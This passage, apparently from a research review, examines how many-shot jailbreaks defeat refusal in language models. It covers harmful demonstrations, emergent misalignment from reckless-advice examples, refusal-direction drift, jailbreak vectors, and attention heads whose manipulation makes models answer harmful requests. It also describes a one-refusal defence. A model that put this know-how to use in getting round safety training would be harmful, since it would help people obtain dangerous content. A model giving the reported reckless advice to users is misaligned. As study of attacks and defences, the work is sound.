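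Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides whatever the model has learned from the examples, and may even determine whether it attends to them. Outputs alone can't establish that. The copied phrase and a stock refusal both belong at the start of a response, so a model that nearly always opens its refusals with the same words will rarely open one with the copied phrase. Gemma could have processed the format as thoroughly as Llama did and still produced its usual refusal.

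Llama's results could come from either two separate mechanisms or a single one that counts examples of each pattern. Across the mixtures, Llama copied the neutral label at a nearly constant rate, 86–92%, while its compliance went from 10.5 points below the starting rate to 17 points above it. All 64 demonstrations carried the label in every mixture, and only the number of harmful ones changed. A single counting mechanism would therefore receive constant evidence for the label and growing evidence for answering harmful requests, which would produce the same results.

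Format also affected compliance. An opening offer of help in the demonstrations raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may make Gemma more cautious or disrupt the way it normally writes compliant answers.

The reported compliance rate is the share of responses that the WildGuard classifier did not label as refusals. Llama's 33.8% compliance without demonstrations therefore does not mean that it gives real help with a third of harmful requests. If harmless demonstrations made its answers vaguer without turning them into refusals, the rate would not show it.

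### Do narrow examples spread to unrelated questions?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested the transfer that the persona reading predicts by studying emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour on one narrow topic spreads to unrelated questions. Unlike the harmful demonstrations discussed so far, their examples paired ordinary questions with reckless advice on money or extreme sports. Learning only to answer whatever the user asks should not make a model answer other questions recklessly.

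Researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers containing harmful advice, either as examples of an assistant's responses or as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked it 64 questions, and another model judged its answers. Misaligned answers were about 30 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as examples than when it appeared as documents, where they stayed below 1%. The difference remained on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime, where the financial examples produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model that had seen the examples advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

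This fits the persona reading, but it would also fit a broad enough task, such as "question in, reckless advice out". Liu and colleagues also tried describing a misaligned character without giving any examples. In the finance runs, the description produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the examples. A model can therefore reach this behaviour without input-output pairs to learn a mapping from, though this doesn't prove that the examples work the same way.

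Other results are harder to explain with the persona reading. Liu and colleagues put the reckless answers into the conversation history as the assistant's own earlier turns, which should be direct evidence about its character. Without an instruction to continue in the same manner, at most 4.8% of the later answers were misaligned. With the instruction, the figure for Gemini rose to around 50%. They acknowledge that instruction-following would explain the rise as well as a change of character would.

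The instruction also let them vary the source of the bad advice. In Gemini, it hardly mattered whether the advice came from the assistant or from the output of a software tool. In xAI's Grok 4.1, the instruction produced misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after the assistant had given bad financial advice, and 1.0% of the time after a tool had. One would expect this if Grok treated the assistant's words, but not the tool's, as evidence about the assistant. However, the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Ackerman and Panickssery similarly describe a jailbroken model as responding as if it were the "fake" assistant in the prompt, and found that harmful examples had less effect when made-up role labels replaced the model's own.

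The spread to unrelated questions is also much less general than many-shot jailbreaking. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 didn't show it in a small screening test, and open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent difference between examples and documents, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect of financial examples was 40.6% with two examples, 39.7% with eight and only 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues used one set of examples for that comparison and can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content or the prompt's length. Still, many-shot jailbreaks normally become more effective with more examples, so the two effects may have different causes.

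### Looking for a persona inside the model

If harmful demonstrations change the model's picture of the assistant, its activations should move along directions that represent character, and undoing that movement should restore refusal.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers build steering vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. They contrast the model's activations when it is prompted to display the trait with its activations when it is prompted to suppress it. Adding the resulting persona vector strengthens the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that examples of a trait in the prompt can strengthen or weaken these vectors, as can system prompts and training data.

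The persona reading requires this movement, but the examples here display the trait itself. In a harmful demonstration, the assistant may answer a dangerous request as courteously as a cooking question, so the demonstrations might move the activations along a direction for recklessness or obedience and hardly at all along one for evil. Even a clear movement along a persona vector would not show that the movement causes harmful answers until someone reversed it and refusal returned.

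Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a more general direction. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's responses. They then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the default assistant. A model's position along the resulting direction indicates how far it is from its usual character. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on other identities, and keeping activations within a normal range along this axis reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona.

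The axis might explain dilution. Lu and colleagues found that how-to questions, coding and other bounded tasks kept models near the assistant end, whereas emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature made them drift away. Much of the ordinary chat that Dai and Patel used as harmless demonstrations presumably belongs to the first group. But unlike many-shot jailbreaks, jailbreaks that assign a character specify who the model should be, so success against one kind is little evidence of success against the other.

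Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, report that jailbreaks that match a model's learned character involve internal representations that overlap with those of emergent misalignment. But they first fine-tuned the models to have a character such as "evil", so their jailbreaks activated a character that training had put there. A normally trained model might respond differently to harmful demonstrations.

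Liu and colleagues came closer to a causal test with demonstrations. In GPT-OSS-20B, they computed a direction from four conditions:

(harmful, continue − harmful, neutral) − (safe, continue − safe, neutral)

Each term is an average activation. "Harmful" or "safe" describes the example answers, and "continue" or "neutral" describes whether the prompt asked the model to carry on in the same way. The subtraction removes the instruction's effect on safe examples and leaves its extra effect on harmful ones. On new questions, the activations moved along this direction as expected, and a direction computed from financial advice also worked for sports.

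Steering with this direction failed, however. The model gave misaligned answers 20.3% of the time without steering. Subtracting the direction reduced this to 12.5% at two lower strengths and 18.8% at the highest, but unrelated control directions had effects of similar size. Adding the direction should have increased misalignment but lowered it to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues therefore claim only that the direction accompanies the behaviour. A null result at one layer of one model does not rule out a persona mechanism, since the cause may lie along another direction or at another layer.

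The direction may also be unstable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that a model can represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. The paper describes this as consistent with a model taking on a role cued by the conversation, which would support the persona reading. But it also means that a persona vector derived from short prompts may not measure the same thing after a hundred demonstrations.

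### Do the two readings exclude each other?

The task and persona readings predict largely the same behavior in the many-shot jailbreak itself. Whether the demonstrations teach the model to answer every request or lead it to act as an assistant that does, it complies with the next harmful request. The readings differ in what else should change. The persona reading is distinct only if its supporters specify in advance which other traits accompany compliance. Otherwise they could invent a character to fit any result, such as an assistant that answers harmful requests and copies labels but gives good advice on everything else.

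A model may also learn both from the same prompt, picking up the layout and style of the answers as it would for any other task while changing its estimate of how the assistant treats harmful requests. We would expect such a model to refuse in the demonstrated format, as Llama does. The balance probably varies with the model and its training. Llama's compliance rate falls below its starting level, which fits the persona reading, while the results for OLMo after preference optimisation don't favour either reading.

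Neither interpretation settles which of the three candidate answers is right. To infer the assistant's character, the model needs information from every demonstration, and the heads that carry it could be the same ones that read translation pairs. If the inferred character then determined whether the model refuses, the result would be *shared reading, separate refusal decision*. Heads that respond only to harmful exchanges could instead carry the information, which would be closer to *separate refusal suppression*. The task interpretation fits *shared machinery* most naturally, but a model could store "answer harmful requests" in components that it never uses for translation.

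## What happens to the refusal signal as harmful demonstrations accumulate?

Harmful demonstrations must eventually change the model's decision to refuse, whether they teach a task or suggest a persona. That decision is visible in the residual stream at the end of the prompt. So if the demonstrations weaken refusal gradually, the activations there for a fixed request should shift as more demonstrations are added.

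### The drift from 1 to 16 demonstrations

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for this shift in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations and recorded the state at the final token. They then plotted these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Harmful and harmless prompts occupied separate regions of the plot. Finally, they put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful query and plotted the new states on the same axes.

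With one demonstration, the states lay among those of harmful prompts and the models refused. The centre of the cluster moved towards the harmless region each time the number of demonstrations increased, and with 16 the whole cluster was on the harmless side. Chen and colleagues conclude that each demonstration shifts the states slightly in a consistent direction.

The orderly movement suggests that something accumulates, but it may not be a loss of refusal. Adding sixteen exchanges also lengthens the prompt and turns a single question into a conversation, and the harmful exchanges all had the same layout. Chen and colleagues did not test whether harmless exchanges before the same query would also move the state. That control would be especially useful for Llama-3.1-8B, because Dai and Patel found that harmless demonstrations can make this model refuse more often. If harmless demonstrations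 also moved its state towards the harmless region, the map would be a poor measure of refusal.

### Lost recognition or a lost decision?

Chen and colleagues describe the query as crossing from the harmful side of their map to the harmless side, but the map can't show that the model stops recognising the harm. It was built from harmful prompts that the models normally refuse and harmless prompts that they normally answer, so it doesn't distinguish recognising harm from refusing.

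For example, suppose that at the final token, harm adds 3 units along one direction and a decision to refuse adds 10 units along a perpendicular direction. Refused harmful prompts then lie at (3, 10) and harmless prompts at (0, 0). On the axis that joins them, harmless prompts score 0 and refused harmful prompts about 10.4. If the model still represents a request as harmful but no longer refuses it, its state is (3, 0), which scores about 0.9. If the model no longer represents the harm either, the score is 0. Both states would appear deep in the harmless region. The second axis of the map doesn't separate them either, since it captures whatever else varied among the original prompts, such as their topic or length.

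Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last token of the template grouped by whether the model refused. The drift was measured at the final token of the prompt, which normally belongs to the template, so it probably reflects the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm.

### Do demonstrations act like fine-tuning steps?

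Chen and colleagues explain the drift by arguing that harmful demonstrations have nearly the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them. Real fine-tuning on N examples would change the weights θ to

θ − α · (g(1) + … + g(N))

where α is the step size and g(i) is the gradient of the loss on example i, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. Moving against it makes the example's answer more likely. Their argument that a prompt can do the same without changing any weights has three steps.

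1. **A token in the prompt is equivalent to a change in weights.** This step uses a result from Dherin and colleagues (2025). An MLP layer multiplies the attention output A by a weight matrix W. If one token is removed from the prompt, the attention output becomes A′. The layer would still produce the same result if its weights changed to W + (W·(A − A′))·A′ᵀ / ‖A′‖². With single numbers, let W = 2, A = 3 and A′ = 2. The original result is 2 × 3 = 6. The new weight is 2 + (2 × 1 × 2)/4 = 3, and 3 × 2 is also 6.
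2. **The demonstrations together are equivalent to a gradient step.** Chen and colleagues write the query's state after N demonstrations as the state that the model would have with weights θ − (η/N) · Σ g(i), where η is an effective learning rate.
3. **The shift is a sum of separate contributions.** A first-order expansion, which keeps only the part of the change proportional to η, gives

shift in the query's state ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · g(i)

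Here Z(x) is the state for query x, and ∇Z(x) describes how that state responds to small changes in the weights. The expansion assumes that η is small enough to ignore interactions between demonstrations, and that the state varies smoothly with the weights, with no sudden switch nearby. Under these assumptions, harmful demonstrations push the state in the same direction as fine-tuning on them would.

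The first step is algebraically correct, but it holds for any token, including a comma. It involves no loss function, so it gives no reason to think the change in weights makes the demonstrated answers more likely. The equivalent weights also depend on the query, because A′ includes the query, whereas fine-tuning produces the same weights for all queries.

In the second step, Chen and colleagues define the state after the demonstrations as the result of a gradient step. The expansion then shows what a small gradient step would do, but not that the demonstrations have the same effect. To support the definition, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that treats in-context learning as a kind of optimisation. They acknowledge that their approximation doesn't capture every detail of the architecture.

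The formula also does not easily explain the drift. If all the demonstrations have similar gradients, their sum grows in proportion to N, but dividing by N cancels that growth. Then 16 demonstrations should move the state about as far as one, unless η increases with N, which the derivation does not require. The first-order assumption is doubtful too, since 16 demonstrations moved the state from one region of the map to the other.

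Even if the argument were correct, it would apply equally if the answers were French translations instead of harmful ones. It therefore fits *shared machinery* most naturally, since one process would turn any examples into a shift in the model's state. But the same formula could also describe updates to different parts of the model. The gradients for harmful answers might fall mainly on the parts that produce refusal, and those for translations on other parts, which would be closer to *separate refusal suppression*.

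Fine-tuning results also suggest a different interpretation of the map. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the models accepted new harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. If demonstrations resemble fine-tuning, we would expect the model to still recognise harm but no longer decide to refuse.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues used their theory to design a defence. After the user's query, they added one short exchange in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, and they used the same exchange for every model and attack. They measured how often a classifier judged the answers harmful on two sets of requests.

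| Model | Harmful answers without the defence | With one appended refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% / 74.8% | 4.2% / 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% / 43.5% | 3.5% / 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% / 10.1% | 4.5% / 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% / 10.2% | 4.2% / 4.0% |

Chen and colleagues report these results for 32 demonstrations. Elsewhere they say Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 demonstrations, so some of the rates without the defence may come from longer prompts. With the defence, the open models' rates stayed at about 4% or below up to 256 demonstrations.

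The effect of the refusal depended heavily on its position in the prompt. On the first set of requests, Llama gave harmful answers 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start, 42.5% when it came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. An older defence that inserts ten safety examples reduced the rate only to 55.0%. The formula for the shift can't explain the effect of position, because it is a sum and gives the same result in any order.

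Chen and colleagues suggest that one refusal can outweigh many harmful demonstrations because it produces an unusually large and concentrated gradient, but they don't report measuring any gradients. Under their own formula, the refusal's gradient would probably be small. The formula takes every gradient at the model's original weights, where the model is already very likely to refuse a harmful request, and examples that a model predicts well usually produce small gradients.

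The refusal also cannot literally pull the query's state back, as they describe it doing, because it comes after the query and a token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones. It must instead act where the model begins its answer. The simplest explanation is that the model copies the most recent response in the prompt.

If the models were only copying the refusal, they would also refuse harmless questions, and they rarely did. Llama's rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. So after 32 harmful demonstrations, the model probably still had some information marking the query as harmful, which the refusal at the end helped it use. This isn't certain, because the harmless questions in these tests did not follow harmful demonstrations. A prompt with 32 harmful exchanges, a harmless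 question and the same refusal would show whether the model could still tell harmless questions from harmful ones.

The defence resembles a reset of the refusal decision, since refusal returns while the demonstrations stay in the prompt. But Chen and colleagues don't report a separate score for learning a new task from examples, so the result doesn't distinguish *shared machinery* from the answers in which refusal is a separate stage.

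### Other jailbreaks and their common direction

Most research on the refusal signal under attack concerns other kinds of jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types, including role-play, unusual output formats and strings of apparent nonsense, in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector from the middle layer:

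jailbreak vector = average of (state with the jailbreak − state for the plain request)

The jailbreak vectors for different types of jailbreak mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Ball and colleagues subtracted each vector from the model's activations on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded, including prompts of other types. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57–71%. Adding a jailbreak vector to the activations on plain harmful requests produced harmful answers 27–93% of the time, compared with 0–19% for a random vector.

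One of the types contained a few example exchanges, which are a kind of demonstration. Subtracting its vector left average success at 0–7%, about as low as for the other types. But the examples were part of a longer set of instructions, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the instructions. Ball and colleagues suggest that many-shot attacks may work through different processes, which they left to future research.

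They also tested whether jailbreaks succeed by making a request look less harmful to the model. They built a harmfulness vector from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them, then measured how closely the model's internal state at the end of the prompt matched it. Successful jailbreaks reduced the match in most of the models, but the size of the reduction didn't track how often a jailbreak succeeded. In Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play prompt that succeeded about 97% of the time reduced the match comparatively little, and the jailbreaks that reduced it most were not the most successful.

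That vector is ambiguous in the same way as the map. Ball and colleagues extracted it at the end of the instruction, where the decision to refuse is already visible, and adding it made models refuse harmless questions. A weaker match could therefore mean that the model had lost its tendency to refuse but still recognised the harm. Averaging over every token instead gave similar results, though the reductions were smaller in three of the four models.

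In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in five models and seven jailbreak methods. Jailbreak prompts moved the models' states towards those produced by safe prompts, strengthened components that favour agreement and weakened components that favour refusal. The study's "demonstration-based" category consists of fixed prompt templates rather than example exchanges, so it didn't test demonstrations in the sense used here.

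### Early heads that fall silent

A change in the state at the end of the prompt doesn't identify the components that caused it. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the refusal direction back through the layers of Llama-3-8B and Llama 2 7B to see how much each attention head contributes to it. They compared ordinary requests, harmful requests the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside a successful jailbreak. Of about 10,000 attacks, only 176 got Llama-3-8B to answer a request it otherwise refused, and only 378 got Llama 2 to do so.

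They first selected heads that responded differently to harmful and ordinary requests, then checked whether the attack changed each head's response. In Llama-3-8B, out of 416 heads:

- 80 responded much the same with and without the attack.
- 21 contributed less to refusal under attack. In both models, more than 60% of such heads were in the first four layers.
- 17 contributed more to refusal under attack, mostly in the middle layers.

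Llama 2 had a similar division, with 43, 20 and 19 heads. The words added by the attacker seemed to cause the split. They pushed the early heads away from refusal and the middle heads towards it, whereas both kinds of head responded about equally to the words of the harmful request.

To test whether the early heads matter, Yin, Han and Li gave the models harmful requests without any jailbreak and pushed the output of selected heads away from refusal. When they pushed eight of the early heads, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 95.0% of the time and Llama 2 did so 81.6% of the time. When they pushed randomly chosen heads instead, even about 20 of them, the rates were only 4.0% and 10.2%. In Llama-3-70B, pushing eight heads had almost no effect, and it took about 40 to reach 97%.

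These interventions show that a few early heads can undo refusal. They don't show that jailbreaks work mainly through those heads, and Yin, Han and Li claim only that this route is sufficient. The intervention subtracted a vector that points towards refusal, so it could push the residual stream away from refusal rather than just remove a head's contribution, as silencing would. The same heads might therefore matter less in an ordinary ablation.

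The evidence for the robust heads in the middle layers is weaker. In Llama 2, the average size of middle-layer activity along the refusal direction fell from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack, even though some heads responded more strongly. Removing the robust heads reduced it to 0.181. These averages ignore sign, so a head that opposes refusal adds to them just as one that supports it does.

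A detector based on many such activations is better evidence that harm remains detectable. It needed no training, and on one set of adversarial prompts it scored 0.976 out of 1 for Gemma 2B, while the model's own refusals scored 0.270. But like a probe, it can't show that the model uses this information.

Yin, Han and Li included many-shot jailbreaks in their collection of attacks, but they pooled all the attacks. They don't report how many of the successful ones were many-shot or whether these affected the same heads. Their results suggest that suppressed early heads could explain the effect of harmful demonstrations, but the study did not test this.

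### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can track the refusal signal as the model considers a request. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and the model complied. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

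The researchers then passed each attention head's output at that point through the probe separately. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Ablating 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. In two of the models, the rate on one benchmark had been about 32%. This is unusually direct evidence that the heads suppress refusal, because removing components that support refusal would have made the models comply more.

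The high score during the reasoning is harder to interpret because the probe may have learned to detect harmful topics as well as refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones. Either way, something in the state still distinguished the request from ordinary ones until shortly before the answer. The researchers also warn that models can compensate for missing heads and that ablating many heads can make the output collapse.

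The models in these experiments received direct harmful requests and adversarial prompts, without harmful demonstrations. The models' own reasoning also contributed to the drop in the refusal signal, since cutting it short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. A many-shot prompt can weaken refusal in a model that writes no reasoning, so heads that act at the end of a reasoning passage can't fully explain how many-shot prompts work. The same heads might respond to harmful demonstrations in other models, but the experiments didn't test this.

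### A common end point

These jailbreaks all seem to leave the model in a similar state just before it answers, with weaker signs that it will refuse. This would happen under any of the three candidate answers, because a direction built by comparing refused and accepted requests may measure the balance between the model's tendencies to refuse and to answer. If harmful demonstrations only strengthened the tendency to answer, as in pattern following, the state could shift along this direction just as it would if they weakened the tendency to refuse.

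The same reasoning explains why jailbreak vectors transfer between attacks. Each vector points from a state in which the model refuses to one in which it complies, so subtracting it moves the model back towards refusal, whichever jailbreak was used. Chen and colleagues derived the appended refusal from a theory about many-shot prompts, but it also reduced harmful answers to 0% for two multi-turn attacks. Defences like these can work against several attacks because they act after the attacks' effects have converged.

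The head-level results suggest that the attacks work by different routes. In the Llama models, attack text affects early heads, while in the reasoning models, the decisive heads are late and act at the end of the reasoning. Because the models differ as well as the attacks, part of this contrast may come from the models. In both studies, manipulating certain heads sharply changed refusal, and there were signs that information about harm survived when refusal failed. Both *separate refusal suppression* and *shared reading, separate refusal decision* require components of this kind.

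Only Chen and colleagues studied harmful demonstrations on their own, and they did not look for the attention heads responsible. None of these studies measured ordinary in-context learning in the same models, so their results don't establish that refusal fails through a mechanism that benign demonstrations don't use. The evidence so far is more consistent with different jailbreaks reaching the same end point through different mechanisms than with a single suppression mechanism behind all of them. The mechanism for harmful demonstrations is still unknown.

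## Are the heads that read demonstrations the ones that carry safety?

One way to look for the mechanism behind harmful demonstrations is to compare the attention heads a model uses to learn from examples with the heads that support its refusals. Researchers can already rank heads by how much they help a model perform a demonstrated task, using function-vector scores, and by how much refusal depends on them, using ablation scores. But no published study appears to have ranked heads both ways in the same safety-trained model and tested them under harmful demonstrations. The closest experiments used false labels, conflicting examples, or jailbreaks without demonstrations.

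### How many shared heads would chance give?

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads. Suppose a researcher takes the top 20 on each list. If the lists had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of shared heads would be

20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.39

The lists share no heads if all 20 on the second come from the 1,004 that are not on the first, which has a probability of

(1,004/1,024) × (1,003/1,023) × … × (985/1,005) ≈ 0.67

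Two unrelated lists share at least one head about a third of the time, so a single shared head is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be on either list. If both kinds of head occurred only in the same ten layers, there would be 320 candidates instead of 1,024, and chance would produce much more overlap.

| | Any of 1,024 heads | Only 320 heads in the same ten layers |
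|---|---|---|
| Expected shared heads | 0.39 | 1.25 |
| Chance of at least one | 33% | 74% |
| Chance of at least two | 6% | 36% |
| Chance of at least four | 0.04% | 3% |

A fair baseline therefore draws random heads from the same layers as the real ones.

The overlap expected by chance depends on how many heads are on each list, and researchers disagree about how many carry safety. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that safety relies on a small subset of heads. *Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates about 30% and finds that two ways of selecting safety heads choose largely different ones. If 30% is right, 20 heads that read demonstrations would include about six safety heads by chance.

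Many studies report overlap as intersection over union, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists. Two lists of 20 heads that share four contain 36 distinct heads, so they score 4/36, or 0.11, far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance. But two unrelated lists that each contain 30% of the heads would score about 0.18, so a score is hard to interpret without the sizes of the lists.

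### What overlap can't show

The two top-20 lists might share no heads even though the two abilities are closely related. Suppose that none of the top 20 safety heads is among the 20 that matter most for reading demonstrations, but ten of them rank between 21st and 60th in that ranking. By chance, fewer than one would rank there on average. Comparing only the top 20 would miss this relationship, which the full rankings would show. Yin and Steinhardt found this pattern for induction and function-vector heads.

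Heads on one list can also depend on heads on the other, even if the lists don't overlap. If a safety head uses information that an earlier head gathered from the demonstrations, ablating the earlier head changes what the safety head does.

Shared heads don't prove a shared mechanism either, because two abilities can use the same heads in different ways. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the circuits for different tasks in Gemma 3 12B, where a circuit is the set of components that produce a behaviour. The circuits overlapped much more in their components than in the connections between them, called edges. The tasks reused the same parts but passed information between them along partly different routes. A head that reads both translation pairs and harmful exchanges could likewise send its output to different later heads in each case.

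A more direct test is whether one ability's circuit can perform the other's task. Researchers run the model on one task, keep the circuit from another task intact, and replace everything outside it with activations from a corrupted prompt. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of the model's normal behaviour that this borrowed circuit reproduces. Suppose the model prefers the correct answer by 10 points on a normal prompt and by 0 on a corrupted one. If the task's own circuit restores 8 points and the borrowed circuit restores 6, the borrowed circuit is 75% as faithful as the task's own. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses this measure alongside overlap because one task's circuit may support another task even when the two tasks' circuits share few edges.

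Evidence from harmless tasks suggests that measuring the overlap between circuits is a poor substitute for testing them directly. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), most pairs of circuits scored 0.20 to 0.30 for shared components. The circuits for three similar text operations (reversing, swapping and shifting) scored 0.36 to 0.42, yet they did worse than the other circuits when researchers tried them on one another's tasks. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), edge overlap between tasks was often only 0.05 to 0.15, and most pairs of tasks outside a few related groups had almost no cross-task faithfulness.

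However, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that faithfulness rewards circuits for including the components that push towards a behaviour, and that a circuit can score well because it omits those that push against it. A circuit that explains how harmful demonstrations lead to compliance might therefore leave out the safety heads, which normally oppose compliance, so they would need to be ablated separately.

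### False labels and the heads that copy them

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied demonstrations that lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly. In 14 text-classification datasets, they gave every example of a class the same false label, labelling all positive film reviews negative, for example. After 40 such examples, GPT-J classified about 37% of new texts correctly, compared with 66% after correct examples. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples had used, so it was imitating them and not just making random errors.

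To find where false examples reduced accuracy, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which turns the residual stream after any layer into a prediction. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after true and false examples. It then diverged sharply at what they call the critical layer, which fell between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J on nearly every dataset. With false examples, GPT-J's prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than its final answer on all but one dataset, an effect they call "overthinking".

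They then tested which parts of the late layers were responsible. Zeroing all the attention heads after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy after false examples from 37.4% to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLP layers raised it only to 38.0%. The effect was smaller in GPT-2 XL, and zeroing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

Halawi and colleagues suspected that some late heads were copying labels from similar examples. They scored each head by how its attention was divided among the earlier labels:

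score = attention to labels of examples in the query's class − (attention to labels of examples in other classes) / (number of labels − 1)

In a toy dataset, the model had to sort objects into three classes (plants or vegetables, sports, and animals). If the query is "beet" and a head places 0.5 of its attention on the labels after tomato, garlic and other vegetables, and 0.2 on the labels of the other two classes, its score is 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. A head that spread its attention evenly over the three classes would score 0. When the demonstrations falsely label each vegetable "sport", the high-scoring head attends to those labels and makes "sport" a more likely answer for "beet".

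Halawi and colleagues called the highest-scoring heads false induction heads. Ablating the top five in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples. Ablating five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy dataset, so the heads' effect on the 14 real datasets is good evidence that the copying is general. The five heads also favoured the false label over the correct one by an average of 6.5 logits (the model's raw scores for each token), against almost zero for random heads.

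After correct examples, the ablation lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points on average, though the drop was larger on some datasets, including 6 points on Ethos, a collection of hateful and inoffensive comments. The ablation also had less effect when the examples were inconsistent, closing only 15% of the gap when half the labels were false. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that it never removed the whole effect, which could mean that other components contribute or that setting a head to zero disturbs the later layers.

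### Do true and false examples use different heads?

A single copying mechanism could explain the results that Halawi and colleagues take as a sign that benign and harmful behaviours are "often processed differently" inside models. When the labels are correct, the copied label usually matches what the model would predict anyway, so removing the copying makes little difference. When the labels are false, the copied label conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict, so removing the copying helps a good deal.

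The scoring method favors heads that attend to the labels of similar examples, whether or not those labels are true, so the heads it selects should copy "plant/vegetable" after correct examples just as they copy "sport" after false ones. The small loss on correct examples therefore doesn't show that other heads read correct examples. The model may simply not need examples to know that a glowing review is positive. A fairer test would use a task that the model can't do without examples.

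False labels, like harmful demonstrations, show the model a pattern that conflicts with its usual behaviour, and they become more effective as the number of examples grows. In both cases, the model may retain the information it needs to behave well. Halawi and colleagues could read better answers from GPT-J's middle layers than from its last one, and other researchers have found signs that jailbroken models still represent requests as harmful.

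The similarity has limits. A head can copy a false label because it is a single token, but the model has to compose an answer to a new harmful request. A model that calls a beet a sport is also contradicting what it has learned about beets, whereas one that answers a harmful request is going against a trained preference and may well have learned the answer. Halawi and colleagues performed the ablations on GPT-J, a text predictor with no safety training, so there were no safety heads for the copying heads to overlap with. Dai and Patel cite this work as evidence about "false or harmful demonstrations", but applying it to harmful ones is an extrapolation.

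### One wrong example among several

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four Qwen and Llama models on two tasks that a model can't do without examples. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which from solved problems such as "8 ? 6 = 14". In the other, it has to learn the meanings of invented words. Without examples, the models got 32–42% of the arithmetic problems right, not far from the one-third expected from guessing the operation, and 3–8% of the invented words. With four examples, they scored 82–99%.

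The researchers then changed one example so that it followed another rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points and by as much as 58, even though the correct examples were always in the majority. On the sums, when the change turned a correct answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the new answer followed the changed example's rule 81% of the time.

Probes could detect both rules in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed the model favouring an answer only in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues therefore looked for two kinds of attention head:

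- **Vulnerability heads** pay a lot of attention to one position in the list of examples, and their output changes greatly when the example there is wrong. They occur mainly in early and middle layers.
- **Susceptible heads** are those whose support for the correct rule over the wrong one drops most when the odd example appears. They occur mainly in late layers.

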